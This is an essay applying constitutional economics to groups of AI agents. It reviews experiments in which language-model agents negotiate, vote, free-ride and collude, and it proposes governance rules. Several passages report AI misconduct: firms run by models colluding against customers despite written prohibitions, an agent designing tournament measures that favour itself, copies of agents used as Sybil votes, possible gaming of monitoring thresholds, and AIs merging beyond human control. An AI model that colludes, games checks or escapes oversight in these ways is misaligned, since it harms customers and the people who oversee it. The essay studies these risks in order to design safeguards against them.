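The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and his neighbours could settle their conflict privately, without regulation. In practice, people first have to find everyone the pollution affects, then agree on terms and make sure everybody keeps to them. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects AI agents to do most of this work. Krier describes a family whose child has asthma. Their agent quotes a price to the agent of any diesel lorry due to use their street, which either pays or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital, all the agents drop their charges.

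This would lower *b*, the cost of dealing with a harm by private contract, and leave less for governments to decide. Krier would still have the state enforce contracts and forbid acts that no price could cover, such as releasing a pathogen, and people would still have equal votes on community values. Krier also calls who starts with which rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality".

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are more cautious. They agree that agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost, but warn that the overall result may be poor even if each person has good reason to use an agent. For example, once sending an offer or an application costs nothing, everyone may receive more than they can deal with.

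AI agents could make some deals worthwhile by reducing the cost of negotiating them. For example, a workshop owner wants to open at night, which is worth 200 to him but would cost each of ten neighbours 10 in lost sleep, so a deal would produce a gain of 100. If finding each neighbour, agreeing terms and drawing up a contract costs 12 in time and fees, the deal costs 120, which is more than the gain, and nobody attempts it. If agents reduce this to 0.50 per neighbour, the deal costs 5 and leaves 95 to share.

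These savings depend on the agents knowing what their owners want. Shahidi and colleagues note that someone selling a house cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, many of them hard to put into words. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a model by Liang in which AI copies of people search an unlimited pool for a partner. If enough traits matter, even small errors in the copies mean that a person would do better to meet just two people herself.

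Agents would also make collective decisions easier to reach. They could read every proposal for a town's budget and negotiate amendments overnight, so *g*, the cost of leaving a matter to the group, would fall along with *b*. Easier bargaining therefore does not always favour private contracts over collective decisions.

### Holding out when talk is cheap

The workshop's owner needs the consent of all ten neighbours, so any one of them can now block a gain of 95. A neighbour who loses 10 may ask for 80. Neighbours had no reason to hold out before agents reduced the cost of the deal.

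Krier recognises this problem and proposes that homeowners facing a developer form a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that members would have no reason to exaggerate, because everyone receives the same price and an inflated figure could make the deal fail.

Whether that is true depends on how the software sets the price. Say three homeowners would accept no less than 10, 20 and 30, and the project is worth 150 to the developer. If all three must get the same price and it has to satisfy each of them, honest figures lead to 30 each, or 90 in total. But if the third owner claims to need 45, the developer will still pay 135, and she gains 15 by exaggerating. The club could remove this temptation by fixing the price before anyone enters a figure. But at a fixed price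 of 25, the third owner refuses, and the club loses a deal that would have benefited everyone. Drexl and Kleiner found a similar conflict between honesty and efficiency in votes with payments.

The club is also voluntary, so a homeowner who wants to hold out can stay outside it. Krier also proposes taxing people who habitually name extreme prices, based on the price they name, and requiring residents who veto a project to compensate those who lose from the veto. Both remedies would discourage bluffing, but they would also charge a widow who truly cannot bear to leave her home. They work by making a veto expensive, which moves the group away from unanimity. Imposing them on people who prefer a free veto would itself require a collective decision.

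Faster talks do not make people reveal what they are hiding either. In the earlier example based on Piazolo and Vanberg's model, a player with a fallback of 10 turned down 30 in the hope of 45, because an 80 per cent chance of another round made refusing worth 38 on average. If agents can start a new round in seconds and the chance rises to 99 per cent, refusing is worth 0.99 × 45 + 0.01 × 10 = 44.65, if the proposer still believes him. Each refusal then does less damage, because the talks rarely collapse, but players are also more tempted to refuse. An agent might be able to prove what its owner told it, but it could not prove that she was telling the truth.

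If all nine club members must agree, any one of them could hold out for more than the others are willing to give, even if negotiating took no time or effort. Agents could therefore make it practical to require very large majorities without making unanimity the best rule.

Easier bargaining also helps people who want to exploit others. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* argues that better coordination tools could make many beneficial trades possible, but acknowledges that the tools carry risks. A majority that wants to tax a minority needs to find its members, keep them together and divide the gains, and agents can help with all of this. When Charroin and Vanberg let simulated voters make deals effortlessly, payoffs fell under majority rule and rose under unanimity. If agents bring real bargaining closer to those simulations, C(*k*) may rise for small majorities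 while D(*k*) falls, and both changes favour requiring more votes.

### Sending a tougher agent

An owner can also choose what kind of negotiator to send. Hadfield and Koh cite Thomas Schelling's observation that a person may gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager than she is to reach agreement. Human negotiators with exactly the right degree of stubbornness are hard to find, but an owner may be able to give an AI agent almost any preferences she likes. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could lead to a "race to the bottom" that destroys the gains from agreement.

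For example, suppose Anna and Ben are dividing 100. Each can send a flexible agent or one that refuses any share below 80. The table lists Anna's share first, then Ben's.

| | Ben's agent is flexible | Ben's agent demands 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's agent is flexible | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| Anna's agent demands 80 | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

If Anna knows that Ben has sent a tough agent, she does best to send a flexible one. If neither knows what the other will do, and both choose in the same way, there is one stable pattern. Let *p* be the chance that an owner sends a tough agent. Both choices must be equally good, so

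80(1 − *p*) = 50(1 − *p*) + 20*p*,

which gives *p* = 0.6. Two tough agents then meet 36 per cent of the time, and each owner gets 32 on average instead of 50. If the tough agents demanded only 60, *p* would be 0.2, the talks would fail 4 per cent of the time and each owner would average 48. However quickly the agents talk, they cannot avoid this loss, because their owners cause it before the talks begin.

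Agents may have one advantage over people. Hadfield and Koh note that agents might read each other's source code and act on what they find. An agent could follow the rule "be honest if the other agent's program is the same as mine, and steal otherwise". Two neighbours who send such agents can cooperate even if they meet only once, because an owner who changes the program to steal loses the other agent's cooperation. But reading each other's code does not settle how Anna and Ben should divide the 100. Anna can write a program that accepts nothing below 80, and letting Ben's agent read it makes her demand more convincing.

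### Merging two aims into one

AIs might avoid repeated bargaining by combining their aims. Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) compares them with two companies that want to cooperate. The companies can trade, which means bargaining over contracts and enforcing them, or they can merge, which makes it harder to ensure that managers serve the owners. Two AIs could merge by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their aims and giving it everything they own. They would have to check only once, during construction, that it will pursue the agreed aim. Dai thought this could lead a whole society of AIs to merge into one.

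Imagine that one AI wants to build libraries and another wants to create parks, and that they have three plans for their joint budget.

| Plan | Value to the library AI | Value to the park AI |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries only | 10 | 2 |
| Some of each | 7 | 7 |
| Parks only | 2 | 10 |

Let *w* be the weight that the merged AI gives to the library AI's values, and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to the park AI's. Building only libraries scores 2 + 8*w*, building some of each scores 7, and building only parks scores 10 − 8*w*. The merged AI will therefore build only libraries if *w* is above 0.625, only parks if *w* is below 0.375, and some of each if *w* is between those values. The two AIs have to bargain over *w*, and each can refuse to merge until it gets the weight it wants.

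They must also agree on how to measure their values. If the library AI doubles all its numbers, equal weights give the plans scores of 11, 10.5 and 7, and the merged AI builds only libraries. Nobody can tell from the library AI's past choices which scale is right, because doubling every number would not have changed those choices.

In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, a merger is a constitutional choice that both sides must accept. A single decision-maker then settles everything. Later decisions take little effort, but the two sides must do all their bargaining over one permanent choice. The AIs also lack the uncertainty about their future positions that helps people agree on rules. The library AI expects to keep favoring libraries, so it can estimate which weights suit it.

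Merging may also be hard for other reasons. Berdoz and colleagues' number game showed that agents can share an aim and still cooperate badly. An AI's aims may also be spread through billions of parameters in a form that nobody can extract and average. Developers already combine models by averaging their parameters, but there is little reason to expect the combined model to pursue the aims of both. However, if some AIs had aims that were easy to separate out, they might merge and outcompete the rest.

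Dishonest AIs may learn to fake evidence of their intentions as fast as others learn to detect the fakes. The two sides could limit this danger by building the new AI where both can watch and transferring their assets a little at a time. Neither side would then have to prove its own honesty.

The ability to merge will probably also develop gradually. AIs that cooperate only somewhat better than people would still have reason to use contracts and laws, and people might notice growing alliances among them in time to respond. This is a good reason not to expect one merged AI to appear suddenly, but AIs could still merge eventually.

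Merging agents that serve people also raises a problem of control. If Anna can shut down or change the merged AI whenever she dislikes a decision, Ben has little reason to entrust his assets to it. If she cannot, she has permanently given up control over the AI that acts for her. An agent instructed to get her a good deal on an engine should not be able to give up that control on her behalf.

### Agents that vote for their own group

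Experiments give some idea of how agents vote when their interests conflict. Ali had one model play three representatives, each told to get the highest payoff for its own group. If a proposal failed, every group received a fallback payoff. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests under both majority rule and unanimity. In each game, exactly one of eight plans would leave all three groups better off than the fallback. Ali ran each game in two versions, so there were 24 votes under each rule.

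Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 proposals passed, and every one left a group worse off than it would have been under the fallback. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. External costs were therefore high under majority rule and zero under unanimity, as Buchanan and Tullock would expect. But the groups missed the compromise 22 times out of 24 under unanimity and every time under majority rule.

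A second experiment shows what happened to the compromises. Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, played 60 games under unanimity. Each game had four plans, one of which was to keep the fallback. Before the proposal, the representative whose group stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could publicly request a different one. The table shows the payoffs in one game.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Other group | Total |
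|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Proposed | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Alternative compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |

The requester voted no, and all three groups ended up with the fallback. The proposer would have done better with the requested plan, and better still with the alternative compromise. In all 60 games, the requester asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but without further help, the groups passed such a plan only six times. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the groups passed one 31 times. A proposer that picked plans at random would have offered a plan that benefited everyone about as often, and one that always put the requested plan to a vote would have offered one every time.

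D(*k*) was high under unanimity in these games because proposers chose badly, not because voters rejected good proposals. Across both versions, voters accepted all 37 proposals that helped everyone, and the requester vetoed all 83 that would have harmed its group. In Miller and Vanberg's experiments, students sometimes rejected offers that a purely selfish player should have accepted. Ali's agents had less reason to do so, because each game allowed only one proposal, so a refusal could not bring a better offer. A simple change of procedure could have removed much of D(*k*) in these games.

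The lack of side payments also mattered. If the representatives could have paid one another, the proposed plan would have been the best choice because it had the highest total. The two winning groups could have paid the requester's group 25, giving it the 58 it asked for, and still kept 123 between them, compared with 111 under the requested plan.

### Models that spare the minority

Kang and Yairi, in *The Impact of Protocol Mechanics and Model Capacity on Emergent Behavior*, compared more and less capable models in negotiations among several parties, varying the voting rule and the order in which the agents spoke. The more capable models did not use majority rule to push a minority aside. They reached outcomes close to the Pareto optimum and to two standard solutions for a fair bargain: the Nash solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution,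 which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

Groups like these would gain little from requiring more votes, because C(*k*) would already be low under majority rule. The less capable models agreed too early and made poor decisions. Their talks were short, but a low decision cost is no advantage if the agents overlook better plans. These models also did worse when they spoke last in a fixed order, and a random order reduced the problem. In earlier work by Kang and Yairi, carefully designed procedures and prompts also made negotiations more likely to succeed.

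Kang and Yairi attribute the capable models' restraint to training on human feedback, in which people reward answers they approve of. The voting rule gives the agents a reason to exploit the minority, but their training discourages it. Yet Ali's GPT-4.1 agents, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, repeatedly passed harmful plans. The games and models differed, so we cannot tell how much of the difference in behaviour comes from Ali's instruction to maximise one group's payoff.

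### Paying into a common fund

Buchanan and Tullock began by asking whether people should act alone or under common rules. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) put language models in a similar position. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game, in which each received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute to a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members.

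If all seven agents pay in everything, each gets 32. But an agent that keeps its 20 tokens while the other six pay in everything gets

20 + (1.6 × 120)/7 ≈ 47.4.

Each agent therefore gains by free-riding, but if they all do it, each is left with 20. Before every round, the agents chose between two groups with separate funds. In one group, members could also spend tokens on sanctions. Each token either rewarded another member by adding 1 to their payoff or punished them by taking away 3. Including a further 20 tokens provided for this purpose, each agent received 52 per round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if everyone free-rode.

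| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 |
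| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

The o1 and o3 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed less than the other models. o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation.

The results for o3-mini's three settings complicate this conclusion, because agents that reasoned for longer contributed more, though they also earned less. At the highest setting, their average payoff was lower than it would have been if nobody had contributed, presumably because they spent so much on punishing one another. The conventional models rarely punished anyone. In the human experiment on which the researchers based the game, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded.

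A later test also casts doubt on whether punishment works among agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that adding costly punishment to a public goods game did not increase cooperation for models of any size tested. The agents often punished the wrong players. They also hardly ever retaliated, since the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12.

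Each agent in these games decided for itself how much to pay, so there was no group decision rule. The results therefore concern *a*, the external cost of leaving everyone to act alone, and suggest that it can vary greatly with the model. They also suggest that a group of agents cannot rely on its members to discipline one another as people do. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

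### Agents that write their own rules

Agents can also take part in constitutional choice. Hota and Jokinen built NomicLaw, a simulation in which language models respond to legal dilemmas by proposing rules, justifying them and voting on one another's proposals. The researchers use the votes to measure how much the models trust each other and return favours.

In such a vote, an agent that can foresee how each rule will affect it has reason to choose the rule that suits it best. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic in which agents in a turf war agreed to hold a performance tournament. The losers stood down, which settled the conflict, but the winner had chosen performance measures that favoured itself. Buchanan and Tullock expected members of a group to reject rules that another member had designed in order to win, but the other agents apparently either did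 not notice or did not object.

### Why restraint may not last

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal, so the contributions show how the models behave without one. A person who sends an agent to negotiate usually has a goal and can change the instructions if the agent does badly. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people repeatedly refined their agents' prompts, and the agents then held more than 120,000 negotiations. Owners who compare results this way may abandon a considerate agent even if they never ask for ruthlessness.

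Relying on restraint is risky under majority rule, because an exploiter needs only enough partners to win the vote. Suppose Anna, Ben and Cora have to divide 90, and Anna tells her agent to find one partner and split the money equally with them. If Ben's agent refuses to leave Cora out, Anna's agent can make the same offer to Cora's. If each of the other two agents has an independent 30 per cent chance of accepting, Anna's agent finds a partner 1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent of the time. Under unanimity it would fail, because the agent of the person left out could veto the deal.

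Developers could make restraint more reliable by training models to refuse such deals whatever their owners say. That would work like a common rule, and each owner could accept it more easily if she knew it bound the others' agents too. Without such training, an owner controls only the instructions to her own agent, so she should estimate C(*k*) from how the other agents would vote if their owners had told them to win.

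## Writing and enforcing rules for a group of AI agents

An owner who can't count on other people's agents to limit what they take can ask for rules before any voting starts. Suppose nine departments of a company share a computing budget, and each has an agent that books processor time. If the agents can draw on the budget freely, each has reason to take whatever helps its department. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that use up a shared daily pool of credits well before it refills. Everyone's work then stops, including that of agents that used few credits.

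A program could prevent this by giving each department a fixed ninth of the budget, leaving them nothing to decide together. But payroll needs most of its time at the end of the month, and research has a deadline in May. They would all gain from sharing time, so they need rules for sharing it. Following Buchanan and Tullock, they would settle whose consent counts, sort their decisions by the harm they could do, estimate both costs for each kind of decision, and choose a rule for each. They would also need ways to enforce and change the rules.

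### Whose consent counts

The agents cast the votes, but a department bears the loss when its work is late, so the departments' consent is what matters. An agent can vote for its department in everyday matters, where a mistake does little harm. The department heads themselves should approve the choice of rules, because an agent may overlook what a rule will do to its principal, as the losers in Anthropic's turf war may have done.

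Some of the people affected have no vote. If the departments run their heaviest jobs in the evening, the company's website may slow down for customers. All nine agents may accept this, so even the unanimity rule doesn't protect the customers. The company could appoint someone to vote on their behalf, or it could set a limit the agents can't change, such as keeping a tenth of the processors free for the website. A limit needs no negotiation, but somebody has to foresee the harm. A representative can respond to new proposals, but may serve the customers badly if they didn't choose her.

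In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) expects this problem particularly for tenants, whose interests may depend on agents they did not commission. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) write that markets run by agents may not account for people who have no agent or do not want one to act for them.

### Why copies should not add votes

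Suppose nine agents, one of them marketing's, have one vote each and a simple majority decides. If marketing starts eight copies of its agent, it has nine of the 17 votes and can decide everything alone. If a proposal needs seven ninths of the votes, marketing needs 28 agents in total, which may still cost very little. The copies add nobody whom a decision could harm. They also add little information, since repeated answers from one model usually contain the same mistakes.

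Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. The company can prevent this by giving each department one vote, however many agents the department runs. *SAGA* (2025), a security design for AI agents, supports this kind of rule because only users can register an agent. If an agent copies itself, the copy keeps its parent's identity and permissions, so it doesn't count as a separate agent.

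On the open internet, one person may register under many names. Tomašev and colleagues discuss "proof of personhood", a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human. Some systems issue it after scanning a person's iris, and others rely on the person's connections to people they have already verified. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving each user the same amount of a virtual currency, which agents could use to bid for computing power. Someone with ten agents would have no more to spend than someone with one, though a more capable agent might still bid more skilfully.

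Other remedies fail if someone can make enough copies of an agent. The protocol in *Deliberative Curation* (2026) gives new agents very little weight until they earn a reputation. But if a new agent counts for a hundredth of a vote, a thousand copies have ten votes, enough to outvote nine departments. Quadratic voting has a similar weakness, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns. Three votes cost 9 from one account but only 3 from three accounts that buy one vote each.

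A group that cannot identify the copies can require more votes. Let *σ* be the largest share of voters that might be fake, and *v* the share of all votes in favour. Even if every fake voter says yes, most genuine voters support the proposal if

*v* − *σ* > (1 − *σ*)/2,

which means that *v* must be above (1 + *σ*)/2. If 20 of 100 voters might be fake, a proposal therefore needs more than 60 votes. *Safe Voting* (2020) states this threshold as a theorem for groups in which everyone votes.

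The fake voters can also vote against proposals. Genuine voters then have at most 1 − *σ* of the votes, which is enough to pass a proposal only if *σ* is below one third. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports the same limit. Where copying an agent costs almost nothing, an attacker can easily exceed this limit, so a group of agents should rely mainly on identity checks.

### Sorting decisions and estimating their costs

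The departments make three kinds of decisions. Routine scheduling decides which jobs run tonight. Moving budget takes processor time from one department for a month and gives it to another. Changing the rules affects every later decision and could take away most of a department's share.

The company can compare the two costs by measuring both in hours of delayed work per department per month. The external cost is the delay a department suffers from decisions it opposed. The decision cost is the delay while agents negotiate, plus the delay when a useful agreement fails.

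A company can also test decision rules before adopting one, which a parliament can hardly do. It can run copies of the nine agents through last year's decisions, requiring five agents to agree, then seven, then nine, and compare the delays. Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests in simulated environments when several organisations' agents will work together. The results will mislead if the departments later give their agents tougher instructions, so the company should include some agents told to win.

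Suppose the costs follow the same formulas as in the club of nine, so that requiring *k* votes has an external cost of *a*(9 − *k*)² and a decision cost of *bk*². The total cost is then lowest when *k* is close to 9*a*/(*a* + *b*).

| Decision | *a* | *b* | 9*a*/(*a* + *b*) | Votes required | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine scheduling | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 5 | 41 |
| Moving budget | 1 | 0.25 | 7.2 | 7 | 16.25 |
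| Changing the rules | 8 | 0.25 | 8.7 | 9 | 20.25 |

Scheduling has the same *a* as moving budget because many small delays can add up to as much as a few large ones. Its *b* is four times as high because the agents make these decisions every day and jobs wait while they talk. Rules of four and five both cost 41, but the departments should choose five because it rules out conflicting schedules.

Changing the rules has a high *a* because it can remove every other protection. If five departments could change the rules, they could lower the requirement for moving budget from seven votes to five and then take the other four departments' time.

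If rule changes require eight votes, each department loses 24 hours a month, 3.75 more than under unanimity. The group should therefore require all nine votes unless each department would lose more than 3.75 hours a month to holding out, in which case it should require eight.

Eight departments could then rewrite the rules at the ninth's expense. The company could limit this danger by guaranteeing each department a minimum share that no vote can take away. If the guarantee halves *a* to 4, requiring eight votes costs 20 and requiring all nine costs 20.25, so eight is the best threshold even if nobody holds out.

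If the company used one rule for all three kinds of decision, the best choice would be to require eight votes, at a total cost of 106. A separate rule for each kind lowers the total to 77.50. But an agent may try to disguise a large transfer as routine scheduling by asking for a few hours every night. The company needs a clear boundary, such as treating anything above 2 per cent of the monthly budget as a transfer, and it should apply that boundary to each department's total requests over the month.

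### Enforcing and changing the rules

The simplest enforcer is a program that controls access to the processors and starts a job only if the record shows enough votes, so an agent cannot gain by ignoring the rule. The program cannot detect when a department lies about a job's urgency, so the company also needs audits and penalties, such as losing priority for a week. De Jasay's question about who restrains the enforcer applies to whoever can alter the program. The company can give that power to people outside the nine departments and let every department read the log.

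The rules should also say who may propose a change, how much notice the others get, who must approve it and what happens if they cannot agree. The departments could let their first rules expire after six months, with equal shares as the fallback, to keep those who benefit from the old rules from blocking reform. Equal shares suit light users better than heavy ones, so the departments would have to agree on this fallback at the start too.

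After a few months, the company may find from the log that an estimate was wrong. Suppose it expected talks about moving budget to take 12.25 hours a month under the rule of seven, but they took 49. That implies a *b* of 1 instead of 0.25, which would make five votes the best rule. Before lowering the requirement, the company should look at the proposals that failed. If most of them would have harmed several departments, the rule was working as intended. If they would have helped everyone, the agents may be making poor proposals, as Ali's did, and a better procedure might save more time than a lower requirement.

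Repeated losses by the same departments are a different warning, because the formula assumes that every department is equally likely to lose. If each transfer has exactly seven supporters, a department should expect to lose two ninths of the time, or 8 times in 36. If legal and design have each lost 30 times, the other seven have probably formed a lasting coalition. The average cost may look acceptable while those two departments do very badly. Requiring eight votes would force the coalition to win over one of them, and a guaranteed minimum share would limit their losses.

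If customers complain that the website is slow, the estimates of *a* and *b* may still have been right for all nine departments. The mistake was leaving out the customers, and requiring more votes from the departments would not correct it.

### Who controls the rules in four designs

Ghoroghi's proposal concerns AI agents that help run buildings. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes an online economy in which agents make some of their own laws. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested sanctions in a simulated market. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) used a search program to find rules for a small simulated society.

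| Design | Who enforces the rules | Who can change them | Whether the agents consented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghoroghi's building | A program that checks every command, with appeals to people | Agents, within limits; higher rules need every class of party and a human signature | To some ordinary rules; the higher rules apply to every agent |
| Ruan and Zhang's economy | Software and a panel of people | Agents for rules about tasks, people for all others | They vote on rules about tasks and must accept the rest |
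| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market | A program | The researchers, between experiments | No |
| Kumar and colleagues' society | Nobody; the agents receive the rules as instructions | The researchers and their search program | No |

### Protecting people who are not at the table

Ghoroghi uses Buchanan and Tullock's comparison of costs to decide which rules should be hard to change. Their method uses expected costs, which depend on probabilities, and people may disagree about how likely a hot summer or a rise in energy prices is. Ghoroghi therefore compares worst cases. A rule should be protected if the worst harm from letting the parties present change it is greater than the worst harm from the delay and rigidity that protection brings.

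Suppose a building has a temperature limit. If the parties present can relax it, absent occupants lose 10 in a normal summer and 100 in a heatwave. Protecting the limit causes a loss of 20 in either case. With a 5 per cent chance of a heatwave, the expected harm from leaving the limit open to change is 14.5, which is less than 20, so protection isn't worthwhile. If some plausible forecasts put the chance at 40 per cent, the harm could be as high as 46, and the limit should be protected under Ghoroghi's criterion. The result depends heavily on which forecasts count as plausible, because one extreme forecast can be enough to justify protecting a rule. The criterion also doesn't determine how many parties must agree to a change.

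Ghoroghi illustrates the design with an office building on a summer afternoon. The electricity grid's agent offers to pay the building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts for two hours. The building operator's agent proposes to cut 150 kilowatts by reducing the cooling, since a larger cut earns more. The tenants' agent may let the normal upper temperature limit rise from 26 to 27 degrees, but no agreement between the agents can raise the protected limit of 28 degrees.

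A separate program predicts a peak of 27.5 degrees, with a possible error of 1.2. The peak could therefore reach 28.7 degrees, so the program rejects the plan. The operator's agent then proposes to cool the building in advance and cut only 120 kilowatts. The new prediction is 26.7 degrees, or 27.9 with the error, and the program accepts the plan 47 seconds after the grid's request. The program applies the margin of error only to the protected limit, because absent occupants, unlike the parties present, cannot negotiate over their own risks.

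Any change to the protected limit needs the consent of every class of party, so a landlord gains nothing by running more agents. Ghoroghi has not tested the design in a building and does not settle who should pay when the program is wrong. Wrong refusals will also be hard to find, because nobody can measure what would have happened under a plan the program refused. If the program instead lets the building get too hot, a thermometer will show it.

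### Agents as lawmakers

In AgentCity, agents make rules about tasks, software carries them out, and people judge disputes. For example, the agents decide how to divide a project and set each part's budget and deadline. They cannot change the voting procedure or the rules the system uses to judge their work. Every agent has a human owner who deposits money on registration and can lose it if the agent misbehaves.

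Each agent has one vote, and a result is valid if 60 per cent of agents take part. In a group of 100, 31 agents could decide between two options by outvoting 29 others while 40 stay away. The 60 per cent requirement is the same for large projects and small tasks, whereas Buchanan and Tullock would set it according to the possible harm.

The deposit makes copies more expensive, but an owner who can afford many deposits can still buy many votes. AgentCity also looks for groups of agents that rank the options in very similar ways. This may catch crude collusion, but it might also flag honest agents that run on the same model. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that small coalitions could escape notice. They planned experiments with 50 to 1,000 agents but reported no results from them, so we don't yet know whether agents would write good laws under this system.

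### Sanctions in a simulated market

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) set out the theory behind the market experiment in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. They argue that training cannot guarantee good behaviour once agents interact, so designers should make good behaviour the most profitable choice. Suppose collusion earns a firm an extra Δ*π* per round, the chance of a sanction is *p*, and the sanction costs *S*. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the condition for deterring collusion as

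*pS* ≥ Δ*π*.

If collusion earns 100 and the firm has a 40 per cent chance of being caught, the sanction must cost at least 250.

In the experiment, two agents each ran a firm and repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. They could collude by dividing the market, so that each firm dominated one product. Both firms might agree to this at their customers' expense. Some agents had no rules about collusion, some received a written prohibition, and some faced a program that monitored the market and imposed penalties. The program first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and could finally suspend it. Firms could also earn credits towards lower fines by competing again. The experiment included 90 runs of each approach, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone or in pairs.

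| Approach | Average collusion (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written prohibition made little difference overall, and two firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Sanctions reduced collusion for every model and pair. The firms still received 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the threat of a penalty alone was not enough to make them follow the rules.

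These results may overstate the benefit to customers. The program checked for specialised firms and for products dominated by one firm, and the researchers used the same two signs to measure collusion. A firm could avoid fines by making some of both products, even if it kept prices high in another way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognise that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and they have not yet tested markets with more than two firms.

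### Rules found by trial and error

Kumar and colleagues placed six agents in two teams on a small grid, where each gathered materials for its team's project. Every ten turns, the simulation removed the agent that had contributed least, until at most two were left. The researchers scored each set of rules by adding half of the agents' productivity to three tenths of their survival rate and subtracting a fifth of their rate of conflict. A language model then revised the rules over 30 rounds of search, keeping versions that scored well.

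The agents scored 0.249 when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, 0.332 under rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after reading a description of the game, and 0.556 under the rules from the search, close to the maximum of 0.6. The first instruction in the rules from the search was to deposit needed materials immediately. Agents following these rules spent 0.9 per cent of their actions on messages and other social activity, compared with 62.2 per cent for agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest. A specific shared rule can therefore cut decision costs sharply, because each agent can predict what the others will do.

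The comparison favours the search because its rules were tuned to this one game, and Kumar and colleagues did not test them in another. They also chose what the score should reward. Still, the agents might have accepted the new rules if asked. Two of the six survived under the general principles and two under the rules from the search, but productivity rose from 30 per cent with the principles to 91 per cent with the new rules. An agent that cared about its team's project and did not know whether it would be among the survivors would have had good reason to prefer the new rules.

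Written instructions worked here without enforcement, although they had failed in the market. This is probably because an agent that deposited its materials quickly also improved its chance of survival, while a firm that obeyed the ban on collusion gave up profit. The nine departments could similarly rely on instructions for a common way of labelling jobs, but not for a limit on processor time, because each agent would gain by exceeding it.
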